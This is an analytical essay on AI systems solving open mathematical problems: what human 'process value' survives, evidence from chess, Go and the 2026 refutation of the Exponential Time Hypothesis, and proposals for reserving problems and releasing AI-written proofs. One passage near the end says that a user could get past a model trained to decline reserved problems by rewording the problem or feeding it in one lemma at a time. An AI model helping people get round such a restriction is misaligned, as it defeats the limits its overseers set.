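When AI solves a problem, people lose only part of the process value. Nobody can now be the first to prove that a fluid can break down under a smooth outside force, but Buckmaster can still look for a shorter proof, and a student who hasn't read OpenAI's proof can still try to find one unaided. The more process value remains, the weaker the case for AI to leave the problem to humans.

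### What an existing answer takes away

Once AI has solved a problem, no person can be the first to solve it. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists fight so bitterly over who discovered something first because recognition for original work is the main reward science offers. Someone who makes the same discovery later gets little of that reward, however hard the work was. G. H. Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of Srinivasa Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery. Ramanujan had worked largely alone and with few books, so the rediscoveries were impressive, but other mathematicians learned nothing new from them.

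A person can still solve the problem unaided if they avoid the existing solution. By Bradford's conditions, this may be as much of an achievement as before. Hearing that a solution exists is some help, though, because someone who is sure of this has less reason to give up. In 1939 George Dantzig, a doctoral student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics lecture, copied two open problems from the blackboard and solved them, thinking they were homework. Knowing whether a conjecture is true or false helps much more. Anyone who has heard that the Jacobian conjecture is false can stop trying to prove it and look for a counterexample. People can easily avoid such news about an old puzzle, but not about a famous conjecture.

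The value of a problem as practice survives almost intact, since students have always trained on problems that somebody had already solved.

Mathematicians can also look for a better proof, and the profession has sometimes rewarded this. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin used complex numbers to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out. In 1948 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a way to prove it without them. This helped Selberg win a Fields Medal, and the two men fell out over the credit. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a more recent example in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, which says that one can check a suitably written proof by reading a few randomly chosen bits of it. Irit Dinur later found a much simpler proof.

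### Chess and Go after computers

Games provide the longest record of what people do once machines outplay them. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one at Go in 2016.

People kept playing chess after computers became better at it. The website Chess.com passed 100 million accounts in December 2022. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* probably did more to popularize chess than any computer. But the numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose interest in a game because a machine plays it better. Interest in Go, by contrast, has declined in South Korea, and in 2024 Myongji University decided to close the Go department it had opened in 1997. This is weak evidence that AI was to blame, because young Koreans had been turning to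 other pastimes since long before AlphaGo.

Professional Go players got better after AI surpassed them. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to rate 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than earlier new moves had been. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals' opening moves improved once they could study with Go programs, and that younger players gained more.

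The ratings should be read with caution because a program produced them. Players who had memorized AI openings would have scored higher without understanding Go any better. Memorization probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because play also improved where the professionals departed from the move the program recommended. The rules barred AI during games, so the professionals had to play first and could study the program's analysis only afterward, an advantage that a student with an AI assistant often lacks.

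Lee was one of the players who stopped. When he retired in November 2019, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated." In later interviews he said he could no longer enjoy the game. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring. He had wanted to be the best, and his complaint was that beating every other person no longer made him the best, not that AI had made Go easier or less interesting. A mathematician who mainly wants to be first is in much the same position, but one who enjoys the work itself is more like the millions of people who still play chess.

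Chess differs from mathematical research in several ways. Two people who agree to play without computers get a genuine contest and can start another one tomorrow, but a theorem stays proved even if two mathematicians agree to ignore the published proof. Nobody needs the result of a chess game for anything else, so a stronger machine doesn't make the players' work redundant. Audiences pay to watch people compete, while universities pay mathematicians largely for discoveries. Chess is therefore decent evidence that AI won't end mathematics as a hobby, but very weak evidence about whether it will survive as a job.

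Openings are the part of chess most like research, because a surprising new move is most valuable the first time someone plays it. Computers have already found many of these moves, leaving fewer surprises, and top players may now play twenty moves from memory. One remedy is a version of chess that Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996, which creates fresh positions by shuffling the back-row pieces into one of 960 starting arrangements. If Tao is right that good open problems are scarce, mathematicians have no such easy remedy.

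### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The best evidence so far about research itself comes from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of conditions on n on-off switches. Each condition names up to three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its stated position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition.

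There are 2^n settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed number c above zero. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs that the conjecture is false. Both companies' models had found a method that takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent. For large enough n, this is fewer than 2^(cn) steps, however small c is.

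The method has no practical use. If we ignore the constant, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, a number with 78 digits. The refutation matters because researchers can learn from it and because much other work assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that rely on ETH or a stronger assumption, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

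OpenAI's model found its method on October 16. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Both accepted a somewhat slower method for the sake of simplicity, and Fortnow suggested starting with O'Donnell's to understand the result. Novaknown cites a report in *Science* that the first version of the AI's proof was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it, so O'Donnell and Kintali did not start from raw AI output.

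Fortnow doesn't mention AI help with the first two simpler proofs. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, but that they used ChatGPT "extensively" to learn about the problem, try out constructions and turn sketches into proofs. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026), a follow-up about counting the settings that satisfy a puzzle, acknowledges similar help from ChatGPT and Claude. These are the researchers' own accounts, and people who work closely with an assistant may overestimate how many of the ideas were theirs. Still, the accounts suggest that both people and AI contributed to the later work.

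People also used the result to prove new theorems. One concerns an idealized computer that can guess at every step and succeeds if any sequence of guesses works. If it makes t yes-or-no guesses, an ordinary computer can imitate it by trying all 2^t sequences. Richard Lipton had conjectured that an ordinary computer needs at most 2^(εt) steps, for any ε above zero, however small. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) proved this two weeks after the refutation.

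Translating the guessing computer's whole run into a 3-SAT puzzle and applying the new method would take longer than trying every guess. The best known translation needs about t log t switches, and the extra factor of log t, which arises from encoding the whole run at once, more than cancels the gain. Strassle and Subercaseaux cut the run into short segments and encode each separately, which replaces log t with the logarithm of a segment's length. To connect the segments, they need to know how the computer moves around its memory between one segment and the next. They don't know this, so they try every possible pattern. As long as the segments are not too short, there are few enough patterns that the method is still faster than trying every guess.

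*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the research that had assumed ETH needs only a small correction, although a *WIRED* headline declared decades of it "irrelevant". The paper returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Roughly, this hypothesis rules out methods that take 2^(n^0.99) steps, or the same with any other fixed power below one in place of 0.99. The AI systems' method is slower than that for large n, so the older hypothesis may still be true. Under ETH, for example, finding a route that visits every point of a flat network exactly once would take at least about 2^(c√n) steps for n points, where c is a constant. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the power of n in the exponent could be slightly below one half, but not below it by any fixed amount.

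Lipton is unimpressed by proofs from AI. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), published eight days after the paper that settled his conjecture, calls OpenAI's October 6 release "industrial pollution". It argues that solving problems without human understanding leaves only "dead logical artifacts." In 1979, Lipton, Richard DeMillo and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and generalizing it. The ETH refutation, which was not part of the October 6 release, went through such a process within weeks, and one result was the proof of Lipton's conjecture.

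DeMillo and Lipton make a stronger point when they write that human attention is limited. ETH was famous, and hundreds of researchers had a reason to care about it. OpenAI also asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to examine the proof, and in *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* they invited colleagues to join them. Few of the 372 problems in the October 6 release will attract that kind of effort.

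Attention may not be enough for people to understand a proof, either. Many people want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but the ideas in its enormous proof are still hard to make out. Experts could extract an idea from the ETH refutation in days, but there is no guarantee that every AI proof contains such an idea.

### Rewarding understanding instead of priority

Simplifying someone else's proof has rarely done as much for a mathematician's career as solving an open problem. If AI solves most of the open problems, universities will have little left to reward unless they give more credit for other work, such as simplifying proofs.

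Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", which shows how anyone would think of an idea. He distinguishes it from a proof as follows.

| Feature | Proof | Motivated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Usually come first | Come in once the reader knows what problem they address |
| Wrong ideas | Not allowed | Often a good place to start |
| Scope | Why the theorem is true | Also why the theorem is worth stating and how people use it |
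| How to judge it | Every step follows or it doesn't | Ask whether it is clear where each new idea comes from |

The argument about cutting a computer's run into segments has this form. It begins with an approach that fails, followed by the reason it fails, a fix, and the next difficulty. A bare proof could have started with the segments and left readers wondering why they were needed.

Sanderson admits that the proposal could look self-serving because he makes videos about mathematics, though he doesn't depend on academic credit. He also concedes that no program like Lean will ever check motivated explanations. His best evidence that the current rewards are wrong comes from Timothy Gowers, who spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which includes expert introductions to more than two dozen fields. Someone looking for a first permanent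 job could hardly have risked this, but Gowers said that winning a Fields Medal had made him feel freer to take on such projects.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want a bigger change. They expect the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" based on priority and lists of publications, and they suggest that departments judge people more by talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. This has a clear advantage when anyone can generate a paper, because a candidate who doesn't understand their own theorem will struggle through an hour of questions about it. But a published proof lets an unknown mathematician impress strangers, as Ramanujan did by sending Hardy his theorems in a letter. Hiring based on conversation could favor people who are confident, fluent in English or already well connected.

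Daniel Litt, who earlier imagined a library containing a proof of every theorem, is optimistic about what mathematicians could do in such a world but worried about their institutions. In *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he says that mathematicians should aim to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians. People can now generate mathematical text without understanding it, and he thinks that if universities keep rewarding the text, human understanding could stall even while AI produces more mathematics than ever. He considers this plausibly the default outcome. He hopes to preserve a community of people who learn exciting mathematics together, with seminars, chance conversations and students knocking on a professor's door.

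Institutions have begun to discuss this. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians met in October, and one of their five working groups dealt with how to evaluate, produce and share research.

### If AI explains better than people

People may not stay better than AI at explaining for long. Fortnow already thinks that Claude writes up proofs better than the model OpenAI used for its October papers. Litt thinks AI is arguably still weaker than people at exposition, asking questions and building theories. But he warns against rewarding these skills for that reason, because models improve much faster than universities change. AI may be producing better explanations than people, for a few dollars each, by the time a department has rewritten its hiring rules to favor good ones.

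One reply is that explanations are for readers, so if AI explains a proof better than any person can, more people will be able to understand it, which is what Sanderson wants. Litt points out that even beautiful expositions written by a machine would not produce human understanding by themselves, because people would still have to learn from them. But Litt's point is a better argument for having people study mathematics than for paying people to write about it.

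Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually surpass people even at choosing questions. They still expect mathematicians to be needed as teachers and interpreters of a human culture, and they add that many positions are funded by endowments that universities can't easily spend on anything else. The endowments may explain why some jobs will last, but they don't give anyone a reason to create new ones. The point about teaching is stronger, since students have long had excellent textbooks and recorded lectures and still come to class. Chess is weaker evidence that people will be needed as interpreters than it seems. People still explain the game to audiences, but for most of the time since Deep Blue, engines offered only a score and a list of moves, so human commentators had little competition. Mathematicians already face some competition from AI in explaining their subject.

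A better reason to keep people working on proofs is that reading a proof may not be enough to understand it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When he started to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity. A clearer manuscript would presumably have helped, but he says he only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote their own proof.

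## Reserving problems and releasing answers

If people sometimes have to work on a proof themselves before they understand it, as Fortnow did, mathematicians have a reason to keep AI away from some problems for a while and to care how companies release the answers to the rest. Mathematicians proposed rules for both in 2026. The rules about releases have had more effect so far, largely because outsiders can read what a company publishes but can't see which problems it attempts.

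### What mathematicians asked for

The most direct rule is to reserve a problem, which means agreeing that AI should not attempt it, or not attempt it yet. It is hard to define what such a rule forbids. Suppose mathematicians had reserved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Ken Ribet had already shown that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. A developer could have obeyed the rule and still solved the reserved problem by proving enough of that conjecture, which is how Andrew Wiles proved the theorem a few years later. Extending the rule to everything that implies a reserved statement wouldn't help much, because people often discover such connections only afterward. A public list of reserved problems would also show a company seeking publicity which ones to choose.

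A gentler alternative is Tao's "analysis-required" label, which suggests a rule that anyone may attempt a problem but must provide more than a verdict of true or false. On September 5, Tao also proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. Both ideas would reward companies for something mathematicians want. But people would have to judge the quality of an analysis, whereas a proof checker can confirm a solution, and companies would be tempted to present minor lemmas as insights.

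The Leiden declaration, from June, covers research with AI more generally. About 60 researchers and policymakers began discussing it in the Netherlands the previous fall. According to Scientific American, they want researchers to disclose their use of AI, journals to review all papers, and universities to get public funding and legal resources so they can keep up with companies. None of these requests would stop people from using AI on a problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 3,000 mathematicians signed, and that one motive was confusion about what AI had and hadn't proved.

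The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) went further in October and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The organizers of First Proof, a test of AI on research questions, had already decided to use only publicly available systems and turned down offers to test companies' internal models, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. In June, thirty mathematicians refereed the answers to the latest ten questions.

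| Proposal | Who has to act | What they have to do | How others would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved problems | Everyone with a capable model | Leave the listed problems alone | Only if someone publishes a solution or an insider talks |
| "Analysis-required" label | Whoever publishes a solution | Explain it as well as prove it | By reading the paper |
| Leiden declaration | Researchers, journals, governments | Disclose AI use, review papers, fund universities | Missing peer review is easy to see, but undisclosed AI use is not |
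| AHM's appeal | Mathematicians | Stop working with OpenAI | From the names on papers and projects, but not if the advice is private |
| First Proof's rule | The organizers | Test only public systems | By running the same systems again |

First Proof's organizers could keep their rule because they wrote the questions and decided who took part. In the first round, they had also solved the questions themselves and posted encrypted answers, so a company could demonstrate its model without using up an open problem. This works well for companies that only want to test a model, but it is less useful to those that want publicity, because few newspapers will report that an AI has solved a problem a mathematician had recently solved.

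### The Advisory Group's recommendations

The most detailed rules come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, they and OpenAI agreed to create an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study instead. AGMAI's members are unpaid and can't make decisions for any company.

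AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (September 29, 2026) begins with a request that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, meaning models that other researchers can't use. The rest is advice for companies that continue to do so.

The opening request differs from a call to reserve problems. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) quotes the group's worry about a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field." A company could remove that worry by releasing its model before trying it on open problems. Mathematicians would then have the same tools as the company, but the problems might be solved even faster, because thousands of people could attempt them at once. So the request would do more for fairness than for anyone who needs a particular problem to stay open.

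OpenAI had announced that it had many results but had given no details. AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views on this situation and received more than 600 replies. It writes that "a clear plurality" supported its recommendations, but a plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected. The survey is decent evidence of how mathematicians interested in the issue wanted OpenAI to release results it already had, but it doesn't measure how many would have preferred that OpenAI never look for them.

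The group then sets out three principles. Companies should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. A company that releases mathematics nobody understands has to make sure that people come to understand it, partly by funding the work this takes. Mathematicians, not companies, should direct that work.

If a mathematician fully understands the paper and takes responsibility for it, the mathematician follows the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. For papers that nobody yet understands, AGMAI recommends that a company take five steps at the time of release.

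1. The company searches the literature and cites the papers that first introduced each idea, even if its model found the idea independently. It also has a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction.
2. It deposits the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. Each paper gets a permanent identifier, and the repository records later changes. The company should not use the release as marketing.
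3. For each result, it publishes the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
4. It formalizes the proofs as far as possible, and says clearly which ones it has not formalized if doing so would take too long.
5. It explains how AI came to work on each problem. When it releases many results together, it also says how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

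After the release, the company pays for efforts to understand the results, with more money for results that are more important and complex. Existing nonprofit institutions decide how to spend the money.

Releasing results "as soon as possible" conflicts with writing them up well. The Fields medallists had complained that companies rush, but during each week spent improving citations, a student may be working on a problem that has already been solved. AGMAI compromises by requiring immediately what a model can do quickly, such as searching the literature, and leaving the slower human work until after publication. This seems sensible, provided the company still pays for that work once the publicity is over.

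In *This is normal bad work*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) doubts that AI companies need a separate standard. Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem already has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known, and to improve on poor earlier explanations. Journals send back papers that fail to do this. By that standard, OpenAI's October papers were ordinary bad work. The argument usefully corrects the idea that AI mathematics is too novel to judge, but the usual penalties are rejection and embarrassment, and a company that publishes on its own site and doesn't need an academic job can tolerate both.

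### Comparing OpenAI's October release with the recommendations

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on October 6, a week after AGMAI published its advice. They cover 372 problems, and Leech and colleagues note that for 27 percent of the problems, OpenAI claims to have solved only special cases.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its recommendations. The table compares the two.

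| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on proprietary models | Used an unreleased model and plans to keep evaluating such models on mathematics | No |
| Thorough citations and readable papers | Promised to improve both in future releases | Poorly |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but keeps every version public | Partly |
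| Model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Published ten reasoning summaries and an average computing time; Leech and colleagues found prompts for the same ten results | For a few results |
| Formalization as far as possible | Formalized about 42 percent and promised more | Partly |
| The choice of problems and the number of failures | Gave the number of problems attempted | Partly |
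| Money for understanding, with nonprofits in charge | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs, but named no amount | Too early to tell |

The first row is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had done much of the testing before AGMAI made its request. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had already reported more than 100 solved problems on September 21. However, OpenAI didn't promise to stop.

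Readers suffered most from the poor writing. Melissa Lee of Monash University, whom theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, described a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin." OpenAI did better with its paper on the Riemann zeta function, which Constantin reports a person edited to make it more readable. That paper, one of the most important in the release, rules out part of the region where a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis could have been.

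Dividing the results among so many manuscripts also makes them harder to check. One 62-page paper is about whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, its proof depends on two other new results in the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. A reader has to check all three proofs to be sure of the first.

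Formalization can take over much of this checking, but according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had formalized the main results of only 300 of its 719 manuscripts. By October 8, OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error, which reduced the total from 722, and had revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues add that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. This should be easy for the zeta function paper, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

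The number of attempts was perhaps the most useful thing OpenAI disclosed. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 percent, whereas OpenAI's earlier announcement gave a rate of 45 percent, presumably for a different set of problems. Anyone who had seen only the earlier figure would have greatly overestimated how often the model succeeds. But supervisors need to know which problems the model failed to solve, and a total doesn't show that.

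The promised funding could matter more than any of this. If understanding and explaining each of the 372 results took one mathematician a year, at $100,000 a year, the total would be about $37 million. The computing for the successful attempts cost about $41,000, at Binder's estimate of $110 for a typical solution. These figures are rough, and many of the results may not deserve a year of anyone's time. Still, a company that had to pay for understanding every result it released would have a strong financial reason to be selective.

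### The reasons OpenAI gave and the response

OpenAI wrote that it wanted to push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics. It also wants to give scientists the model that produced the results, and says it has to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to develop better tools. This is a fair argument for testing a model before release, but not for testing it on 4,000 open problems. A company can learn a lot about a model from problems whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published, as in First Proof.

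AHM (2026) replied the next day that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and called the release "a demonstration of power." It accused OpenAI of deriving legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring AGMAI's central request, and rejected the claim that the release advances mathematics.

Aaronson notes that people widely mocked the sentence about not asking, and he imagines Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all these identities. The mockery is deserved, because mathematicians seldom wait to be asked before proving a theorem. AHM also goes too far in denying that the release advances the subject, since Roman Sauer and Dana Moshkovitz both saw something to learn from it. But AHM is right about AGMAI's opening request, which was for OpenAI to stop. OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on the group's recommendations and didn't mention that request.

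Aaronson adds that AHM's members speak only for themselves, though he too wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) describes a profession split between excitement and alarm. That split makes a boycott hard to sustain. A boycott could also backfire, because the mathematicians most concerned about human understanding would be the ones refusing OpenAI's funding for it.

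### Why it is hard to keep a problem open

Even if mathematicians agreed on a list of reserved problems, one developer could undo the agreement. Suppose four developers are working on the same reserved problem, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of solving it in any given month. The probability that one developer fails in a month is 0.9, so the probability that all four fail for a year (48 developer-months) is 0.9^48, or about 0.6 percent.

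| Developers still trying | Chance the problem is open after a year | Average time until someone solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6% | 2.9 months |
| 3 | 2.3% | 3.7 months |
| 2 | 8% | 5.3 months |
| 1 | 28% | 10 months |
| 0 | 100% | Never, unless a person solves it |

So if three of the four developers abstain, the fourth will probably still solve the problem within a year. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real monthly chances. With all four trying, the problem would have an even chance of lasting a year only if each developer's monthly chance of solving it were as low as about 1.4 percent.

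The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that attempts are independent. Developers train their models on many of the same papers, so a problem that is too hard for one model is probably too hard for the rest, and a model that failed in March will often fail again in April. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the problem is beyond every current model, and that otherwise each developer has a 20 percent chance of solving it each month. Each developer's chance in the first month is still 10 percent, but the chance that the problem remains unsolved for a year is now about 50 percent if all four try and 53 percent if only one does. The three developers who abstain achieve very little, because the fourth will most likely solve the problem anyway if current models can.

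Members of the public make it even harder to keep a problem reserved. A hundred hobbyists who each have a 1 percent monthly chance are about as likely to solve the problem as ten of these developers. OpenAI said that nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a single agent, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Once a model that strong is on sale, anyone with a subscription can attempt a reserved problem with little effort.

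Abstaining also makes cheating more attractive. With four developers in the race, each has about a one in four chance of being first within the year. If three drop out, the fourth's chance rises to 72 percent. A developer that suspects a rival will keep working while others abstain has little reason to abstain itself.

### What could make developers hold back

Research on the human genome provides a precedent. In 2003, geneticists, funders and journal editors met in Fort Lauderdale and agreed that large sequencing projects should release their data immediately and that other scientists would let the projects publish the first full analysis. The US National Institutes of Health later gave contributors of certain genetic data up to a year in which only they could publish on it. In 2009, a group retracted a paper from a leading journal because it appeared before that period ended.

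This worked reasonably well because users had to sign an agreement to get the data, and because breaking it meant publishing a paper under their own names. Nobody has to sign anything to read a conjecture, but mathematicians could still copy the time limit. A developer that would never agree to leave a famous problem alone forever might agree to give a group until next June to finish its work, and a short wait is also easier to monitor.

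The terms should be in writing, because even collaborators can misunderstand one another. A group of mathematicians, most of them early in their careers, spent almost two years planning and building a formalization of a theorem about packing balls in eight dimensions. A company they were working with then used its AI system, Gauss, and a lot of computing power to finish the formalization. The group had not expected this, but there was no rule against it.

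Outside inspection would help verify that developers who promise to leave a problem alone do so. A run of 10,000 agents, like the one on Navier–Stokes, is hard to hide from a company's own staff, but a single three-hour prompt could easily go unnoticed, so inspectors would need to search records of what the company had asked its models. The company could also train its public models to decline reserved problems, though a determined user would reword the problem or feed it to the model one lemma at a time. These measures would not cover models that people can download and run themselves.

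It may be easier to make solving a reserved problem less rewarding. A company that mainly wants publicity needs respected mathematicians to praise its result, and they could decline to do so if it has broken an agreement. The proof checker Lean weakens this sanction because it can do most of the checking that companies once needed experts for. But experts still judge whether a result is important, and journalists will keep asking them.

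### Keeping a solution secret

A developer that has already solved a problem might keep the answer secret to protect other people's work on it. Public-key encryption is a similar case. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented what was essentially the RSA scheme, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently in 1977. They lost nothing from the secrecy, since they still got to work on the problem, solve it and become famous for it. But the public had to wait four years for the method, and Cocks went without recognition for more than two decades.

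That secrecy was complete, while OpenAI's was only partial. On September 21, OpenAI told mathematicians that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it took 15 days to publish the solutions. During that time, anyone working on a well-known conjecture had to wonder whether the model had already solved it, which is probably worse for process value than hearing nothing. AGMAI asked about this situation in its survey, and its first principle favors prompt release.

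Complete secrecy has other drawbacks. Someone who urgently needs an answer won't ask for it if they don't know it exists, so a company can't rely on releasing solutions only when a need arises. Mistakes also last longer when nobody outside the company can look for them. OpenAI removed the papers with the sign error within two days of publishing them. Secret results also widen the gap between companies and everyone else, because a company can build on its unpublished theorems.

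A company that waits may also want to be able to show that it was first. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and he revealed the solution two years later. Today a company could hold back a proof and publish its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long proof, but it lets anyone confirm later that the file hasn't changed.

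This would protect the company's claim to be first but hurt the person it was supposedly waiting for, who might finish after two more years and then learn that a machine had solved the problem first. If the aim is to leave the problem to people, the company should give up its claim to priority. It could deposit the proof with an independent institution that agrees to publish it on a fixed date, or sooner if somebody needs the result. The institution would also agree to give full credit to anyone who finds a proof before then. It would have to keep the list of deposited problems secret, or outsiders would be in the same position as they were on September 21.
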